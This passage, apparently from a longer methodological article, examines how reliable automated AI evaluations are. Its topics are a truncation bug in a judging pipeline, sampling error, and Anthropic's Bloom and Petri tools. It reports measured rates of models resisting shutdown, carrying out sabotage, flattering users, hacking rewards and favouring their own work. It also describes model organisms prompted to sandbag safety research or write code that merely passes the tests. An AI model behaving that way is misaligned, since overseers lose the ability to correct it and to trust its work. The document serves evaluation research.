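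One of the three judges, GLM, had a selection accuracy of 0.64 on 500 Turkish items but 0.96 on an English benchmark. A pilot with 50 items had given 0.54. Ballı found a plausible cause in technical reports, which suggested that GLM was trained on relatively little text in languages other than English and Chinese. A controlled experiment then seemed to narrow the explanation to an interaction between GLM and DeepSeek's writing, because GLM scored 0.61 on 200 items written by DeepSeek but 1.00 on items written by Gemini.

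Ballı then read the items and found that none of DeepSeek's false answers was usable. Of these answers, 81% contained only the start of a conversational opening, such as "Of course", 12% repeated the faithful answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments. The program had limited DeepSeek, which had to write a passage, to the same five tokens as the judges, which only had to reply "A" or "B". Gemini's requests ran through separate code without that limit.

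With a limit of 300 tokens and a stricter prompt, 98.8% of DeepSeek's false answers were valid. GLM's selection accuracy rose from 0.61 to 1.00, and the supposed weakness in Turkish disappeared. The paper's methods section defines "selection" as agreement between verdicts when the options have different labels, but its results use the term to mean success at finding the faithful answer. GLM's factual accuracy, reported separately, also recovered from 0.845 to 0.99.

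A larger sample could not reveal the fault, because it reduces only random error. Going from 50 to 500 items cut the standard error from about 7 points to 2, but it only measured more precisely how GLM handles broken items, because all the items came from the same broken generator. Replication repeated the fault for the same reason. The experiment with Gemini correctly showed that DeepSeek's items were different, but it changed both the model and the code, so it could not show which caused the difference.

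Ballı had already noticed that DeepSeek's answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45, but took this to mean that short answers were harder for a weaker judge. Reading the answers revealed the cause of the difference in length.

Short answers also distorted the measurement of a real preference. Given a plain answer and the same answer with a bullet point, DeepSeek chose the bullet point 43% of the time for Turkish answers of one or two words and 81% of the time for answers of 16 words or more. If only the broken items, with their very short answers, had been used, DeepSeek would have seemed to slightly prefer plain text.

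### Checking the distortions

Faulty distortions could make a question-generating evaluator look less or more sensitive than it is. If a quarter of the distortions leave the text unchanged, a true average fall of 40 points in the score is measured as 30. If the program that distorts the texts also cuts them short by accident, the evaluator looks too sensitive.

A program that makes distortions by a fixed rule can also check them automatically. Ballı wrote a program to change the first number in each of 50 sentences and deliberately made it skip some at random. Comparing each sentence with its original identified all 20 skipped sentences and all 30 changed ones, at no cost. This kind of comparison would have caught only the 12% of DeepSeek's answers that were exact copies, so distortions by a language model need more checks. Liu and colleagues discarded edits that had little effect or cut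 the text short, as well as contradictions of sentences that were no longer in the passage.

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from every combination of model, language and prompt before calculating any results. If a share $p$ of the items is faulty, the number needed to see at least one faulty item with probability $C$ is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

A 99% chance of finding at least one faulty item requires reading 13 items when 30% are faulty, 44 when 10% are faulty, and 90 when 5% are faulty. Reading 20 items will almost certainly reveal a fault that affects 30% of items, but has about a 36% chance of missing one that affects 5%.

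According to *SANE* (2026), which presents an automated test for judges, people validated every distortion in the FBI benchmark. *SANE* and *Judge Reliability Harness* instead use a language model for this step, which costs less but may miss errors that the validating and editing models share.

The benign controls need the same checks. One paraphrase published by Liu and colleagues changes "wrong and horrible" to "incorrect and deeply wrong", which arguably loses some of the original's force. If a control loses meaning, its score should fall too, and subtracting that fall makes a sensitive evaluator look less sensitive than it is.

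## Evidence from a tool that generates tests of AI behaviour

Some evaluators write whole test conversations instead of questions and score how a model behaves. In December 2025 the AI developer Anthropic released Bloom, a free program that generates these tests for any behaviour a researcher can describe, such as flattering users or resisting shutdown. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) repeated several of the program's steps and checked whether it detects behaviours they had planted.

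### From a description to a score

The user first writes a seed configuration. This is a file with a description of the behaviour, any example conversations, the choice of models, and settings such as the maximum number of turns. Despite the name, it does not fix the program's random choices. Bloom then works in four stages:

- Understanding: a language model reads the description and examples and writes a fuller account of what to look for.
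- Ideation: a model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt for the target, which is the model under test.
- Rollout: a model holds the conversation with the target. It plays the user and makes up the results of any software tools that the target uses.
- Judgment: a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behaviour.

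The scenarios play the role of a question bank, but the conversations adapt to the target's replies, so two targets with the same scenarios still face somewhat different tests. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of $n$ conversations with a score $s_i$ of 7 or more:

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge 7]$$

The threshold can magnify small differences between judges. If one judge gave every conversation a 6, a judge that scored each one a point higher would raise the elicitation rate from 0% to 100%.

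### Three suites of 100 conversations

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage when instructed to, resisting shutdown, and favouring their own work when judging. For each model and behaviour, they generated three suites of 100 conversations. Each suite is a full rerun because it can have new scenarios. They describe the variation in the elicitation rate as generally low.

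Sampling theory predicts low variation for suites of this size. If the conversations are independent, the rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points when the true rate is 50%, 3 when it is 10%, and 1 when it is 1%. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so a short error bar may be due to chance.

The large differences between models are much larger than this noise. In the results Anthropic published with the tool, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted shutdown in 10% of conversations and Claude Opus 4.1 in 85%. Smaller differences are less certain. Most of OpenAI's GPT models favoured their own work at rates between 53% and 61%. With 300 conversations per model, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two such models is about 8 percentage points, so even the highest and lowest rates in this group are hard to tell apart.

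Rates near zero look especially stable because they have little room to vary. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.00 for encouraging delusions, so its three suites must have agreed closely. But a model with no high-scoring conversations out of 300 could still have a true rate of up to about 1%, which would matter for a chatbot that holds millions of conversations.

In a separate test, Gupta and colleagues ran suites for three behaviours five times each. The rate for resisting shutdown varied most, which they attribute to longer conversations and to GPT-5's inconsistency as a judge. But each suite used a different evaluator and target, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributed.

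### Five judgements of each transcript

To isolate the judge's variability, the researchers had several models score the same transcripts five times, using 50 from each of three suites. They added unique text to every request so that the service could not reuse stored work. The Claude judges' scores hardly varied, and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed a score. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially without extended reasoning and on transcripts with higher average scores.

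A consistent judge can still be wrong, so the researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, compared with 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.47 for GPT-5. With 40 transcripts, the gap between the two Claude models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 probably is not.

In this test, the more consistent judges were also more accurate. A likely reason, Gupta and colleagues note, is that they had refined the judge's instructions by correcting mistakes the Claude models made. GPT-5 might do better with instructions refined for it in the same way. The human scores also came from the tool's developers, so they show whether the judge's scores match the developers' understanding of each behaviour, which other people might not share.

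### Five repeats of each scenario

The researchers next ran each of 50 scenarios five times and compared the spread of each scenario's scores with their average. Scores varied little in scenarios with very low or very high averages, but varied a lot in those with averages in the middle. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the scenarios in the middle are "inherently unstable" because small differences in a conversation can push the target's behaviour in either direction.

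A score with a minimum and a maximum would produce part of this pattern regardless of how the target behaved. Every score $x$ lies between 1 and 10, so $(x-1)(10-x)$ is never negative. Averaging this product over the repeats gives a limit on the standard deviation $\sigma$ for any average $\mu$:

$$\sigma \le \sqrt{(\mu-1)(10-\mu)}$$

The standard deviation can be at most 4.5 points when the average is 5.5, 2.8 points when it is 2 or 9, and zero when it is 1 or 10. Using only five whole-number scores can restrict it further. For example, an average of 1.2 requires four scores of 1 and one of 2, so the standard deviation must be 0.4.

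The small spread at the ends is therefore largely a result of the bounded scale, but the large spread in the middle helps distinguish between patterns of behaviour that have the same average score. Scores of 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6 average 5.4, and so do scores of 1, 1, 5, 10 and 10. The first set would mean that the target reliably shows a mild form of the behaviour, and the second that it sometimes shows the behaviour fully and sometimes not at all. Dividing each standard deviation by the largest one possible for that average would show whether scenarios with middling scores are less stable than the scale alone would make them.

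The same caution applies to human ratings. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) had five people rate each of 50 conversations from 1 to 5. The ratings had a standard deviation of 0.33 for clear failures, 0.67 for passes and 1.01 for borderline cases. The researchers attribute the higher figure for borderline cases to their ambiguity. But the largest possible standard deviation on this scale is 2 points when the average rating is 3, and only 1.3 points when it is 4.5. If borderline cases averaged about 3 and passes about 4.5, the standard deviation was about half its maximum for both.

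### Ten model organisms

To test Bloom's sensitivity, Gupta and colleagues made ten model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known behaviour. Each was Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a description of a quirk added to its system prompt. The researchers hid this description from the judge, generated three suites of 50 conversations for each model organism, and did the same for the unmodified model (the baseline). The table shows some of the elicitation rates, with ranges where results with and without example conversations differed.

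| Quirk | Baseline | Model organism |
|---|---|---|
| Defends the dignity of objects | about 0% | 68–72% |
| Agrees with mistaken users | about 0% | 43–45% |
| Writes code that only passes the tests | about 39% | 86–87% |
| Promotes itself (with examples) | about 65% | about 57% |

Bloom separated the model organism from the baseline for nine of the ten quirks, all except self-promotion. When the researchers read the self-promotion transcripts, they found that the baseline promoted itself about as often as the model organism. The eight-point gap in the table is small enough to be chance.

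According to Bloom's summary of the self-promotion suite, the baseline promoted itself "when explicitly prompted", particularly when users asked it to compare itself with human experts. Another possible explanation, then, is that the scenarios invited self-promotion, which would give both versions high rates even if the baseline rarely promoted itself unasked. Reading the transcripts confirms that the behaviour occurred in the test but doesn't show how common it is elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues report this kind of review only for the quirk that failed, so similar problems with the other nine could have gone unnoticed.

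A prompted quirk is also easy to detect. The researchers put the same description in the model organism's prompt and in Bloom's seed configuration, so the scenario writer designed situations for exactly the behaviour that the model organism had instructions to show. For quirks that Sonnet 4 was already known to have, they used Sonnet 3.7 as the baseline, which tends to widen the gap between the model organism and the baseline.

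A natural tendency has no such description. It may appear only in situations the scenario writer does not think of, or in a form the user's description does not cover. It may also be rare. If one model shows a behaviour in 2% of conversations and another in 5%, a laboratory would need about 585 conversations with each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, nearly four times the 150 in this experiment. For the quirk of defending objects, the gap was so large that ten conversations per model would usually have been enough.

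The results for subtler quirks support the same conclusion. Flattery and increasing pep, in which the model grows steadily more enthusiastic, had rates near 100% in the model organisms. Quirks such as secretly doing worse work on safety research had much lower rates, even though the model organisms were explicitly instructed to show them. A harder sensitivity test would use models trained to have a behaviour, with a seed configuration written by someone who had not seen the training material.

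### Changing the models that run the test

All three suites in the main experiment used Claude Opus 4.1 as scenario writer, conversation partner and judge. To see how much this choice matters, Gupta and colleagues had Opus 4.1 write scenarios for three of the quirks, then had four different models hold the conversations while keeping the targets, scenarios and judge the same.

For the "increasing pep" quirk, the model organism scored an average of about 6 points above the baseline with most of the conversation models, but only 1 point above it with GPT-5. The model organism had the same instructions in both cases, so the quirk was still present. GPT-5's messages may have done little to prompt more cheerful replies, but the published results do not identify the cause.

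A laboratory that used only GPT-5 to hold the conversations could have repeated the test many times and found a gap of about 1 point each time. It would have had good evidence that its result was stable, and might have concluded that the model barely had the quirk.

The test also depends on which model writes the scenarios. Gupta and colleagues had four models each write 100 questions to test for political bias. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral, Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant, and Kimi K2 wrote the most with a conservative slant. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. The researchers classified the questions but did not report how target models answered them, so the effect on bias scores is unknown. Still, a model that is neutral about policy details and partisan when asked for its opinion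 would probably look less biased when tested with GPT-5's questions.

Rankings can be more stable than scores, because a change that raises every model's rate equally doesn't affect their order. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how often they favoured their own work, while varying one setting at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every value of a setting gives the same ranking. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example conversations, 0.63 when they varied conversation length, and 0.38 when they varied the evaluator's reasoning effort. They describe the rankings as mostly robust to the first two settings.

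Most of that agreement could come from a single model. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 came last every time and the other three finished in random order, W would average about 0.7. Values of 0.66 and 0.63 therefore give little evidence that the order of the other three was stable. The value of 0.38 is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate in every configuration, because a model that came last at all four levels of reasoning effort tested would make W at least 0.60.

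### Petri Bloom

Anthropic also developed Petri, a related tool in which an auditor model follows human-written instructions to explore a target's behaviour. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. According to Anthropic, the third version of Petri, released at the same time, works with Bloom. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* combines the two, generating scenarios as Bloom does and using Petri to run and score the conversations.

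Petri Bloom saves its scenarios as files and reuses them until the user asks for new ones. Its option for repeating a test therefore measures variation in the conversations and judgements, but not in the scenarios. A full rerun requires overwriting the saved files. This also replaces the scoring rubric, which a model writes for each behaviour, so the standard for a score of 7 may differ slightly in the new suite.

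The program can also make small changes to each scenario, such as giving the user a different name. These edits work as benign controls because they should not affect the target's behaviour. Other variations add emotional pressure, which might affect it.

By default, the auditor in Petri Bloom cannot rewind a conversation and try a different approach. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that rewinding helps researchers find examples of a behaviour but makes its frequency hard to define. For example, if a target says it is being tested, and the auditor rewinds and gets a conversation without that remark, it is unclear whether the scenario should count as the target noticing the test.

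### Independent evidence from 2026

Several outside groups used Bloom or Petri in 2026. The studies below show how much the results depend on choices that a rerun keeps fixed, though they do not repeat Gupta and colleagues' stability checks.

Studies that use Bloom differ widely in the number of scenarios and the amount of human checking, so two elicitation rates can have little in common beyond the tool. *Story Imprinting* (2026) used Bloom to test whether models give harmful advice after a rude message, with GPT-4.1 as auditor and judge. The test had only 12 scenarios, so each made up about 8% of it. Petrova and Burden used only Bloom's first two stages, and people reviewed every machine-written scenario before it was added to their set of 904.

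The way a laboratory combines repeated conversations also affects the score. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, used 100 fixed scenarios to test whether a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, encourages self-harm. With one conversation per scenario, the model's average score was 23.5% of the maximum. When they held eight conversations per scenario and kept the highest-scoring one, the average was 51%. The 23.5% describes a typical conversation, while the 51% is closer to a worst case. Petri Bloom averages repeats by default but can also report the highest score.

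Changing the model sometimes makes little difference. Skapars and Manino ran Gemma 4 26B on their own hardware to write the scenarios, hold the conversations and judge them. They compared it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found the two interchangeable, and the scores the two models gave as judges agreed closely.

The most direct evidence about the auditor comes from Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*. They used Petri to test two models for reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to finish an impossible coding task. They varied the auditor and the material it could consult. Three judges scored the conversations from 1 to 10, and each figure in the table is the average score for about 20 conversations.

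| Auditor | Target | No extra material | With a real codebase | With records of a related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

With Grok 4.5 as both auditor and target, the score ranged from 1.3 to 9.1, depending only on what the auditor could read. A short summary of an earlier benchmark produced most of the increase, even without the records of how the target had behaved in it. This suggests that the auditor had learned what kind of test to write, rather than the target's weaknesses. The increase disappeared when the researchers described reward hacking in different terms.

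The set-up can affect which model looks worse. When GPT-5.6 Sol, as the auditor, tested for sycophancy (here, supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user), DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 5.7 and Grok 4.5 scored 3.4. When the auditor also had a codebase, the scores were 4.1 and 5.0. The second gap alone could be due to chance, but the change in the difference between the models' scores is larger than chance would usually produce.

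Slater and colleagues used Petri without Bloom's scenario writer, so the auditor had more freedom than it would have in Petri Bloom. Detailed scenarios might reduce the differences between auditors, although GPT-5 missed the increasing-pep quirk even with them.

Making tests more realistic can also change the scores. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes edits that made scenarios less obviously artificial. Several target models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they missed opportunities that had become harder to notice. Anthropic advises comparing models with one another instead of relying on absolute scores, which depend on a "largely arbitrary" mix of scenarios.

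A laboratory can test several configurations without running more conversations. For *Petri 2.0*, two auditors each ran 181 scenarios on every target, and three judges scored each transcript. A laboratory with a budget of 300 conversations could similarly split them between two scenario writers and two conversation models, with 75 per combination. The overall rate would have about the same sampling error as 300 conversations with one combination, and a gap like the one for increasing pep would be easy to see.
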